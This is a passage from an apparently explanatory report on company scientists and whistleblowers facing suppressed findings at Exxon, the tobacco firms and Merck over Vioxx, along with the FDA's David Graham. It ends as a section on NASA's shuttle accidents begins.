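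The two scientists who defended the early work in 2015 did not depend on Exxon. Hoffert, retired from New York University, wrote that the company should take credit for its researchers' predictions instead of employing "denialist lobbyists". Morrel Cohen, a senior scientist who had left Exxon in 1996, confirmed that people in the laboratory had been very aware of the greenhouse effect. Both spoke to reporters long after the company's public campaign began. Neither Inside Climate News nor Supran and colleagues describe a climate scientist who resigned from Exxon in protest or whom the company punished for objecting.

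This leaves several explanations for the silence. Some researchers may have agreed with Raymond that cutting emissions would cost too much, whatever they thought of his science. Others may have felt that their job required only that they publish their results, as Hoffert's account of separating science from politics suggests. They had also seen the company lay off much of the staff, which could have made them cautious. And because the evidence was already in journals, a researcher might have thought that speaking out would add little. But an Exxon scientist who contradicted Raymond in 1997 would have shown the public that Raymond's own staff disagreed with him, which no academic could have done.

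Objections made inside the company may still come to light. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that Massachusetts, which is suing Exxon over its climate statements, has filed previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations. Joseph Weissman, a scientist who worked on fuel made from algae, testified that the clauses of a company press release promoting the algae programme were "patently false. And I told them so." His testimony is quoted in Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (2026), an opinion article by a critic of the company, which includes only a few lines of the deposition. Nobody has reported that Exxon's climate modellers objected internally to its public claims, as Weissman says he did.

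### Whether internal debate became deception

Part of ExxonMobil's reply concerns its accusers. Its *Notice of Removal* (2020), filed in the Massachusetts case, attributes the suit to a plan by plaintiffs' attorneys, activists and special interests. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the company also argued the state was punishing it for its views on public policy. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the ExxonKnew controversy* (2020) points out that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of the campaign against the company. The funding may help explain why the documents received so much attention, but it doesn't change what Cohen or Glaser wrote.

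A stronger defence is that critics have recast an ordinary internal debate as deception. Exxon's scientists did disagree, as Glass and Cohen did in 1981, and Callegari told colleagues in 1984 that nobody had established that the models were valid. Eight of the 16 projections in the 2023 study come from published papers, which a company trying to hide the science would have been unlikely to allow. Whether to cut fossil-fuel use was also partly a question of cost, and an executive who had read Cohen's memos could still reasonably disagree with an environmentalist about that.

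The documents support this defence on policy but not on the science. The staff argued about how much warming would occur and when. Supran and colleagues found no company scientist who suggested that human-caused warming would not occur, or that the uncertainty was too great to tell it from natural change. But Raymond wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. ExxonMobil could point to Flannery, who had apparently changed his mind since 1985, but others at the company were still publishing projections of substantial warming in 2003. The 1988 memo is also hard to describe as part of a scientific debate, because it was a proposal for what to tell the public.

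### Two scientists dismissed in 2020

Exxon's treatment of two later employees, Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, shows the risk of objecting openly. Both were computational scientists who worked on oil production. In April 2019 ExxonMobil told investors that it could produce more than a million barrels a day from the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, as early as 2024. Gulden analysed drilling times for more than 10,000 wells in part of the basin and found that they had barely changed for several years, but the planners had assumed that drilling speed would more than double within five years. Burch calculated that this assumption alone raised the 2025 forecast for one area by 45 percent.

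Burch and Gulden both told managers that the public figures were misleading. Burch raised the matter at a staff meeting in October 2019, and Gulden reported possible securities fraud to human resources soon afterwards. Both still worked at ExxonMobil in August 2020, when the *Wall Street Journal* told the company that it was preparing an article about ExxonMobil's Permian plans. The company then searched for the source of a suspected leak, and dismissed Gulden in October and Burch in December.

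Gulden and Burch complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Department of Labor agency that investigates such cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. OSHA's *Secretary's Findings* (2022) record ExxonMobil's defence that it had lost confidence in Gulden, who had criticised the company and was looking for other work, and that Burch had sent work files to his personal email account. Burch denied that the files held confidential information, but he had deleted them, so neither side could prove what they contained.

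OSHA found that ExxonMobil had not shown by clear and convincing evidence, as the law required, that it would have dismissed the two anyway. Both had exemplary records, and the company gave no evidence that it had ever disciplined anyone else for such a breach. Its auditors had told a vice president that they considered Gulden "guilty" by association because the article quoted her husband.

Gulden's husband, Enrique Rosero, a former ExxonMobil geoscientist, told the newspaper that the company had punished him for questioning its climate strategy. OSHA did not rule on his claim. His objection was closer than his wife's to one the climate researchers might have made, but it fits less easily under a law about shareholder fraud, whereas Gulden and Burch could point to a figure in a filing to investors.

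In October 2022 OSHA ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate both scientists immediately, but the company refused. The payments listed in the order total about $768,000 before legal fees, although the US Department of Labor announced more than $800,000. In April 2023 a federal district court ruled that it had no power to enforce the order, and the scientists appealed. The appeal judges "seemed exasperated" with the company at a hearing in March 2024, according to Law360's *Lindsey Gulden, et al v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

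Meanwhile the department's proceeding had run for more than 1,150 days without a final decision. In June 2024 Gulden and Burch took the whole dispute to federal court, as the act allowed. On 15 October 2024 the appeal court ruled that the order they were trying to enforce had lapsed when the department's proceeding ended, as Proskauer's *Third Circuit Refuses to Enforce Preliminary Reinstatement Order Issued by OSHA* explains. The judges did not decide whether ExxonMobil had dismissed the scientists illegally, and Gulden and Burch had to argue that question again in a new lawsuit four years after losing their jobs.

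## Tobacco company scientists and the research that was shut down

Exxon's climate modellers published in journals, so outsiders could compare their findings with what the company's executives said. The large American cigarette companies did much more to prevent such comparisons. For decades they denied that anyone had proved smoking harmful or nicotine addictive, while their lawyers helped decide what company scientists could study, write down and publish. Most of what is known about this comes from court cases and three scientists who spoke out in the 1990s: Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele of Philip Morris, and Jeffrey Wigand of Brown & Williamson.

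### Lawyers in the laboratory

The fullest description of how lawyers controlled research at R. J. Reynolds is a 104-page memo that the company's own law firm wrote in 1985. The firm prepared it to help defend Reynolds in court, using company files and interviews with current and former staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*, Reynolds generally did not allow research on smoking and health in its own laboratories, and lawyers chose the outside projects and researchers. One lawyer told scientists to write "alleged" whenever they mentioned carcinogens.

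In 1953 Claude Teague, a Reynolds scientist, wrote a report on the large body of evidence against smoking. By his account, the lawyers said it should not circulate. A few years later Alan Rodgman, also at Reynolds, confirmed that cigarette smoke contained benzopyrene, which causes cancer. The company's president said he was "somewhat perturbed". Soon afterwards, Rodgman recalled, the president said in a speech that Reynolds scientists had searched diligently for benzopyrene in cigarettes and could not find it. In the mid-1970s the lawyers stopped another scientist from publishing a method for removing carbon monoxide from smoke.

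The lawyers worried about these results because people who sue a company can demand its internal documents. Keeping research abroad made that harder, and Reynolds kept some of its work in Germany. Companies could also claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Sending a lawyer a report on tumours in rats does not by itself make the report privileged, but the other side must still persuade a judge to reject the company's claim, which takes time and money.

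A company could also stop the research. In March 1970 Reynolds closed a laboratory in North Carolina where researchers exposed mice, rats and rabbits to smoke. Joseph Bumgarner had studied whether smoking caused emphysema, a lung disease, there. He testified that he and 25 colleagues had to hand their notebooks to the legal department before the company dismissed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996). Bumgarner strongly suspected that Reynolds closed the laboratory because a court could subpoena the results. A lawyer for Reynolds replied that most of the laboratory's work was for other businesses and that the company no longer needed the laboratory after selling a subsidiary.

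A Philip Morris memo provides independent evidence of what the laboratory had found. In December 1969, a Philip Morris employee reported a conversation with a Reynolds scientist whose rats had developed emphysema after exposure to as many as 500 cigarettes. Bergman and Zill reproduce the memo in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. The memo shows that Reynolds had an awkward result three months before it closed the laboratory, but not that the result was the reason for the closure.

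Reynolds's general counsel said of the 1985 memo that lawyers for a company facing so many lawsuits would naturally take an interest in such matters. Any company in that position would reasonably want a lawyer to check how its reports were worded, but that does not explain why lawyers should decide whether a way of making smoke less poisonous could be published.

### DeNoble and Mele's rats

Philip Morris hired DeNoble in 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, to study how nicotine affects behaviour. He was a young psychologist who had shown that monkeys would dose themselves with alcohol and a sedative, according to Salon's *Civil Warrior* (2000). The company's chemists were altering the nicotine molecule to find a substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, DeNoble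 recalled thinking that a tobacco company wanted his help in making its product safer.

To judge a substitute, DeNoble and Mele needed a good test of nicotine itself. They put a rat in a chamber with two levers and connected one of its veins to a pump. One lever did nothing, and the other delivered a dose of nicotine. If the rat pressed the nicotine lever more and more often, and kept doing so, nicotine was what psychologists call a reinforcer.

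Earlier researchers had used food to induce rats to press a lever for nicotine, which made it hard to tell whether the animals wanted the nicotine. DeNoble and Mele left out the food and delivered each dose in 3 or 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats pressed for nicotine, and when each press delivered less of it, they pressed more often.

They then gave the rats one of two other drugs to find out where nicotine was acting. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not take nicotine. Hexamethonium blocks its effects elsewhere in the body but not in the brain, and rats given that drug kept pressing. The reward therefore came from nicotine's action on the brain. DeNoble believed they had used 18 rats in all, comparing each animal with itself under different conditions.

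The results did not prove that nicotine was addictive. Rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine or amphetamine, although alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. In a separate experiment, taking nicotine away from rats that had received it regularly did not change their behaviour, which was evidence against physical dependence. DeNoble explained in memos to managers that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive. "You cannot prove addiction from a rat," he later told Congress, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, but he thought the studies were a strong indicator of it.

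### The withdrawn paper and the empty laboratory

In January 1983 Philip Morris let DeNoble submit the lever-pressing study to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it for publication in September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it, and he did. The only study they encouraged him to publish found no withdrawal effects. The company promoted him on 1 August, so it evidently did not regard him as a troublemaker.

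DeNoble's account suggests that the executives and lawyers objected to his findings rather than to him. When he presented them in New York in late 1982, a senior executive asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry on rats pressing a lever. Early in 1983, several lawyers came to the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its files. An outside law firm also analysed the studies for Philip Morris. Its analysis, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only. Privlog*, opens with a label used to claim legal privilege.

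That November, Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be the president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The lawyer then asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure to test for addiction. DeNoble said it was exactly the procedure the National Institute on Drug Abuse would use to show that people might abuse a drug.

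On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager praised his work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble testified that the reason he heard was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

Philip Morris kept DeNoble on its payroll while he looked for work, and he found a job at a drug company within a week or two. Even with a secure income, he was not free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement that, like OpenAI's exit agreements decades later, had no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused.

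The next year he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission and spoke at two conferences. DeNoble said they took the risk because the company's only reason for holding the work back was that it disliked the results. A Philip Morris lawyer sent warning letters, writing in the second that any further breach "will result in action being taken". DeNoble was frightened and called the journal. One paper had already gone to press, but he withdrew the lever-pressing study for a second time. It had still not appeared in a journal when he testified in the federal case about twenty years later.

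### Release from secrecy

Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble around February 1994. He told them he was under a secrecy agreement, but by early April he had met staff of Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health, and David Kessler, the FDA commissioner. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Kessler had already disclosed the withdrawn paper's existence at a hearing and that Waxman released it. Philip Morris denied that it had found nicotine to be addictive or had suppressed the results.

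The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking* recounts that on 14 April the heads of the cigarette companies told Waxman's subcommittee under oath that nicotine was not addictive. At the same hearing, members of Congress asked William Campbell, the head of Philip Morris, to release DeNoble and Mele from their agreements, and he said he would. The two men testified two weeks later. The company had enforced the agreements by letter for a decade, but they were much harder to defend in public, where a refusal would have looked like an admission.

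A Philip Morris executive responded that DeNoble had changed his opinions and now made his findings sound more dramatic. This may be partly true, since his memos in the 1980s were cautious. But the company's own annual reports recorded the experiments, so the main results did not depend on his memory. DeNoble also testified that he never heard anyone at Philip Morris seriously challenge the premise that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effects on the brain.

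Waxman conceded that Philip Morris owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. The study still mattered legally because it contradicted what the company was telling the public.

### Wigand at Brown & Williamson

Wigand was more senior than DeNoble and had a harder time. Brown & Williamson hired him in 1989 to run research and development, and his salary reached about $300,000. Brenner (1996) wrote in *The Man Who Knew Too Much* that Wigand was unsettled to find no toxicologist or physicist on the staff.

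Wigand said he had hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette. After scientists from the company and its affiliates met to discuss one, a company lawyer cut down the minutes. Thomas Sandefur, a senior executive who later became chief executive, told him to stop because work on a safer cigarette would imply that the existing ones were unsafe. Wigand also wanted to remove coumarin, a flavouring that had caused tumours in animals, from a pipe tobacco. He later testified that Sandefur refused to remove it immediately because sales would suffer. The company disputed his account.

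Brown & Williamson dismissed Wigand in March 1993. That autumn it sued him, claiming he had broken their agreement by discussing his severance terms with a former colleague. He depended on the severance package for health insurance, and one of his daughters needed expensive care. To settle the dispute, he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. That September he had phoned an anti-smoking researcher to ask for help exposing the company, but the researcher suspected he was an industry spy. Wigand later advised the FDA in confidence.

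In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for *60 Minutes*, a CBS news programme. CBS's lawyers warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for inducing him to break his contract, perhaps for billions of dollars. Truth is a defence against libel, but the lawyers feared it would not protect CBS against this claim, and the network held the interview back. In Iowa PBS's *Mike Wallace Reflects on the 60 Minutes Tobacco Story Controversy*, the interviewer pointed to another possible motive. Larry Tisch, who ran CBS, also had an interest in Lorillard, a tobacco company that was discussing buying some brands from Brown & Williamson.

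Meanwhile Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, subpoenaed Wigand. He gave a deposition there in November 1995, although a Kentucky court had ordered him not to reveal company secrets. The deposition was under seal, but the *Wall Street Journal* obtained a copy and published it in January 1996. With the main allegations already in print, CBS had less to fear and broadcast the interview in February.

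Wallace told viewers of *60 Minutes* that there was by then a second story, about a company trying to destroy a man's reputation. Investigators working for Brown & Williamson had compiled a 500-page dossier on Wigand's past, which the company's representatives gave to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* checked it and found little support for many of the serious charges. Brenner, quoted in *Vanity Fair*, called the effort an organised campaign to draw attention to "who Wigand was rather than what he knew". Even if true, the personal charges would have had little bearing on whether coumarin caused tumours.

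Wigand taught high school chemistry in Kentucky, according to the Carnegie Council's *Jeffrey S. Wigand*, and later lectured and consulted on tobacco. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against him as part of a settlement with the states in June 1997. Penn Today's *The man who smoked big tobacco* reported that he told an audience at the University of Pennsylvania he had suffered greatly but would do it again.

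### How the documents came out

Individual smokers had sued the industry for decades with little success. The companies contested every motion until the plaintiffs' lawyers, who were paid only if they won, ran out of money. One Reynolds lawyer boasted in a memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the company won by making its opponent spend all his money. State governments were harder to outspend, and they could compel witnesses such as Wigand to testify.

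An anonymous source also helped by leaking thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* analysed these papers in 1995, together with others from Congress and a former executive, and concluded that lawyers had steered scientists away from particular lines of research. This was odd, because a company that did not believe smoking was harmful, as Brown & Williamson claimed, should have expected the research to clear its product. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that in July 1995 Waxman put secret Philip Morris papers into the Congressional Record, using the legal protection that members of Congress have when they speak in the House.

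A judge in Minnesota's lawsuit rejected the companies' privilege claims on thousands of documents because there was evidence of crime or fraud. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost. A congressional committee then published 39,000 documents, including the 1985 Reynolds memo.

The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. It listed the 1986 letters to DeNoble and Mele among the alleged racketeering acts. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that different companies had at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", destroyed scientific reports and improperly claimed privilege over many thousands of documents. An appeals court upheld the findings in part, and the Supreme Court declined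 to hear the case in 2010.

Judge Kessler ruled that one of the government's claims, that the companies had kept safer cigarettes off the market on purpose, was unproven, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. DeNoble and Wigand both believed their employers had turned away from safer products. The evidence that companies suppressed research is therefore stronger than the evidence about why safer cigarettes never reached the shops.

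### The scientists who did not object

Most tobacco company scientists never objected in public, and the documents reveal little about their reasons. Some seem to have accepted the lawyers' role as part of the job. Rodgman wrote in a note that he had destroyed reports and letters "for legal reasons". Robert Di Marco, who became Reynolds's research director in 1982, recalled an understanding that the lawyers controlled work on smoking and health. Scott Appleton, who had worked for Reynolds and then Brown & Williamson, was still employed by the industry when he testified in Minnesota. He said he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising scientists on their reports, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*.

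Others complained to the company's lawyers. In interviews for the 1985 memo, Reynolds scientists gave numerous examples of research they could not publish. They probably expected attorney-client privilege to keep the interviews secret, which makes their complaints more credible than statements prepared for the public. But the law firm was preparing a defence, so it had little reason to record why the scientists had stayed.

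Many colleagues also knew too little to object. For its first two years, DeNoble's group could not discuss the details of its work with other researchers at Philip Morris. Staff brought the animals in at night or early in the morning, and only managers at director level or above could receive the written reports.

DeNoble at first cooperated willingly with Philip Morris. He and Mele found that acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect on rats. In January 1982 he sketched a cigarette filter that would let the company adjust the amounts of acetaldehyde and nicotine substitutes while removing some of the gases in smoke. A colleague thought the filter might also reduce carcinogens. DeNoble did not know whether the company ever used the idea. He later turned against the company because it refused to let him publish.

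## Drug company scientists and hidden safety data

Philip Morris could keep DeNoble's nicotine study to itself because no agency had to approve a cigarette before the company sold it. In the United States, a drug company must submit its trial results to the FDA before selling a drug, and the agency's scientists can check them. The company's employees may also have a financial reason to report misconduct, since a federal law gives insiders who report fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Despite these arrangements, Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, from May 1999 to September 2004.

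### What the regulator sees and what the law rewards

Before a drug goes on sale, the burden of proof rests on the company. To win approval for Vioxx, Merck gave the FDA results from trials with about 5,000 patients, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008). In those trials Merck looked for stomach damage, the main drawback of older painkillers, and it designed none of them to measure heart attack risk. Once the FDA approved the drug, Merck could keep selling it while the two argued about new evidence.

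The reward comes from the False Claims Act, which forbids submitting false claims for payment to the government. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) describe how it works in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. A whistleblower files a complaint under seal in a federal court, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses must pay a fine for each false claim and three times the government's losses. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery, or up to 30 percent if the department doesn't take over, though whistleblowers who proceed alone rarely recover much. Legal fees and taxes come out of the whistleblower's share.

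The False Claims Act protects the government's money, so it helps patients only when a danger to them also involves defrauding the government. In 2008 Merck paid $650 million to settle claims about Vioxx and another drug, but the claims concerned unpaid rebates and payments to doctors who prescribed the drugs. Kesselheim and colleagues summarise 17 settlements by drug companies, and only four of the summaries mention false or missing safety information. A scientist who thinks her employer has misread a trial has no evidence of a false claim for payment to bring to court.

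### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Merck had reason to worry about Vioxx's effect on the heart before it began selling the drug. In a study Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found that Vioxx roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin, a substance that counteracts clotting, in volunteers' urine. Less prostacyclin could mean more clots and so more heart attacks. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) report in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that the academic authors toned down their paper when Merck asked them to. Krumholz and his colleagues had worked on the litigation against Merck at the plaintiffs' request.

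In 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs. The trial barred aspirin, which many people take to prevent heart attacks, and excluded patients known to need it. This was reasonable because aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, but it also kept out many of the patients most likely to have a heart attack. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes emails from February 1997 in which Merck scientist Briggs Morrison warned that patients without aspirin would have more clots, which would "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, also a Merck scientist, replied that leaving out people with heart disease might keep a difference between the groups from showing.

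By March 2000 Merck had the results of a trial of Vioxx. The drug halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial that November. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), gave the numbers with and without three heart attacks that the article had left out. The rates here are calculated from their figures. A patient-year is one patient followed for a year, or two patients for six months each.

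| Data | Vioxx: heart attacks (per 1,000 patient-years) | Naproxen: heart attacks (per 1,000 patient-years) | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted to the journal | 17 (7.3) | 4 (1.7) | 4.25 |
| With the three omitted cases | 20 (7.4) | 4 (1.5) | 5.00 |

According to Curfman and colleagues, at least two of the researchers who wrote the article knew about the three cases more than four months before publication. The researchers later said they had stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped collecting other data, without a clear reason. Merck gave the full figures to the FDA, which made them public in 2001, so the duty to report to a regulator worked to that extent. Doctors who relied on the journal had to wait until 2005 for a correction.

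The omission lowered the ratio only from 5 to 4.25, and the article's wording probably misled readers more. The article gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but it reversed the comparison for heart attacks and gave naproxen a relative risk of 0.2. Readers told that naproxen patients had a fifth as many heart attacks would wonder whether naproxen protects the heart, whereas "five times as many on Vioxx" would have directed their attention to Vioxx.

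### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The article favoured the second explanation, on the theory that naproxen keeps blood from clotting as aspirin does. When Reicin looked for evidence in March 2000, the only study she could find was of a different painkiller. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory.

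By a rough calculation, naproxen could account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it. In four trials that Berman cites, aspirin cut heart attacks by about 30 percent. If naproxen worked equally well, there would be 70 heart attacks on naproxen for every 100 among similar patients taking nothing, so a harmless drug would look about 1.4 times as risky as naproxen. The ratio in VIGOR was 5. That estimate was imprecise because it was based on only 24 heart attacks, but even the low end of its 95 percent confidence interval was 1.68.

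Later evidence supported this. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, estimated that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14 percent. They also pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib). By the end of 2000, these trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

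Merck also pooled its trials. Its analysis, published in 2001 with five employees among the seven authors, found no excess of heart attacks and strokes compared with painkillers other than naproxen. Briggs Morrison had objected to this kind of reasoning in an email that August, complaining that colleagues were pooling data to support a hypothesis they already held. He called the exercise "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

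### What Merck's scientists believed

Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, had been alarmed by the VIGOR results. In an email on 9 March 2000 he wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based", meaning that they came from the same biological action as the drug's benefits. Kenneth Frazier, Merck's general counsel, later said that Scolnick wrote this on the day he saw the results. According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*, Frazier added that the company then checked two trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo in Alzheimer's patients and found no extra cardiovascular risk.

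That defence explains why Scolnick might have changed his mind, but the Alzheimer's trials were less reassuring than Frazier suggested. *Reporting bias in medical research* states that Merck's own analysis of the trials in April 2001 found significantly more deaths from all causes among patients on Vioxx, and that the company did not promptly publish this finding or report it to the FDA.

Scolnick still had doubts in January 2001, and he took them to the one person above him who could act on them, Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin. He told Gilmartin that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. Yet when the FDA proposed a label that October which mentioned the heart risk, Scolnick continued to defend the company's position, writing to a colleague that "we will not accept this label".

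More junior scientists faced the same pressure over individual cases. In another trial, a 73-year-old woman taking Vioxx died soon after telling her son that she had chest pain. Eliav Barr, the Merck scientist who had to classify the death, thought a heart attack was the most likely cause but offered to call it unknown if that was easier. His superior preferred "unknown" so as not to "raise concerns". Merck says the concern was that people would ask why it had not identified the heart attack at once. Maria Lourdes Villalba, an FDA scientist, later read the case and reached the same conclusion as Barr, but she did not know his view. Merck had to send the FDA its data, but not its staff's emails about the data.

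Berman concludes that Merck's scientists knew Vioxx was dangerous. But in 2006, after a 20-month investigation, a law firm hired by Merck's board found that no senior scientist in the company's research laboratories had believed before 2004 that the drug promoted clotting. According to the firm's report, quoted in Pharma Marketing Network's *Merck Management Is Exonerated*, Scolnick, Gilmartin and others said that they or their relatives had taken Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it. Merck paid for the investigation, and an outside lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that law firms in that position are "not paid to be impartial". But people who knew that a painkiller caused heart attacks would be unlikely to give it to their families.

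The emails fit a third account better, in which Scolnick and his colleagues suspected a danger, found an explanation that suited the company and came to accept it without being sure. They can fairly be blamed for not finding out. In 2000 Merck considered a trial to measure the risk to the heart, but its staff saw no "compelling marketing need" for one and feared it would suggest a lack of confidence in Vioxx. Because the drug was already on sale, Merck could keep selling it without the trial. Berman names no Merck scientist who took these doubts to the FDA or the press.

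### Critics outside the company

Doctors who spoke publicly about the risk could lose income from Merck. Gurkirpal Singh of Stanford gave paid lectures for the company, and in 2000 he began to mention heart attacks in them. In an email obtained by NPR (2005), a marketing manager argued against supporting his "negative messages", and Merck cancelled many of his lectures. James Fries, also at Stanford, complained to Merck in 2001 that its staff were threatening to withdraw research money from the universities where critics worked. An internal Merck list described some doctors as "neutralised". The company said this meant persuading them to take a balanced view.

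In February 2001 a panel of FDA advisers recommended that the label warn doctors about the results of VIGOR, but none of them suggested withdrawing the drug. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the panel, cautioned against overstating the risk, but six months later he and two colleagues called a trial of the heart risk mandatory (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001). The FDA and Merck negotiated over the label until April 2002, two years after the company had the VIGOR results.

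The answer eventually came from a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. It compared the drug with a placebo, so nobody could attribute a difference to naproxen. Topol (2004) reports in *Failing the Public Health* that 3.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9 percent on the placebo. Merck learned of the results on 23 September 2004 and withdrew the drug a week later.

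The internal messages became public because Merck fought the lawsuits that followed. It won 12 of the 17 jury trials after the first, because plaintiffs could seldom prove that Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack. In November 2007 it settled most of the remaining claims for $4.85 billion.

### David Graham at the FDA

Some of the sharpest criticism of the FDA came from David Graham, an associate director in its Office of Drug Safety who had worked at the agency for 20 years. He had studied Vioxx and heart attacks in the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser, a large health care organisation. In 2004 he said that his supervisors had delayed the study. Steven Galson, who directed the FDA's drug centre, replied that Graham's exchanges with his supervisors were ordinary scientific review, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found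 Cardiovascular Risks*. Galson also said that Graham had missed his own deadline. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a supervisor who asks for another revision is improving a study or stalling it.

On 18 November, seven weeks after the withdrawal, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx might have caused up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. He said the FDA, as it was then organised, could not protect the country from another such drug. HealthDay (2004) reported that agency officials defended their record the same day.

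Graham feared for his job and had gone to a group that protects whistleblowers. FDA managers called the group anonymously to discredit him, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx*. But the Whistleblower Protection Act covered him as a federal employee, which it did not do for Merck's scientists, and a Senate committee wanted to hear from him.

The FDA also treated outside critics with suspicion. That autumn it dropped Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, from a panel on drugs of the same type as Vioxx after he publicly questioned the safety of one of them. Officials called his stated opinion an "intellectual conflict of interest" and said they might reconsider their decision. In 2001 the agency had let experts with financial ties to drug companies sit on the Vioxx panel.

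### Insiders who sued their companies

Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified in the 17 settled cases. Twenty-two had been employees of the company they reported. Most of the employees noticed the misconduct after joining the company or moving to a new post. People who had been in the job for years may have stopped seeing it as unusual, or may have accepted it.

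Eighteen of the 22 employees first tried to fix the problem internally, some by going to the chief executive. Managers told twelve of them to follow orders. Eighteen also reported pressure from the company after they complained. Some said that colleagues stopped speaking to them or that their sales territories became impossible to work. Five lost their jobs, and five said that the company had kept them from getting work elsewhere. The False Claims Act forbids retaliation, but a manager can set unreachable targets and then dismiss someone for missing them.

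When asked about their motives, 11 of the 26 cited personal integrity, seven justice and seven protecting the public. Five wanted to avoid blame if the fraud came to light, and some gave more than one reason. All of them said the reward had not motivated them. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people have an obvious reason to say this, but the claim has some support because only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. Others learned about it from lawyers they had consulted about something else, such as unfair treatment at work.

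The Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the study as a summary of conversations. The sample is small and includes only people whose cases succeeded. Whistleblowers whose cases failed probably fared worse, since they went through similar hardships without receiving a payment.

Successful whistleblowers received a median of $3 million after fees and taxes, but most thought this too little for the time they spent and the damage to their careers. Only two of the 22 employees stayed in the industry. Cases took 4.9 years on average, and at least eight of the employees were in severe financial trouble during that time. One lost two houses and his retirement savings. Kesselheim and colleagues suggested giving whistleblowers temporary income or medical benefits during a case, since the eventual payment comes too late to help with bills such as the mortgage.

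## NASA engineers before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. Their managers supported them at first but had changed their minds by about 11 p.m. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after NASA's own engineers had failed to get pictures of its damaged wing.

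### The joint and the cold

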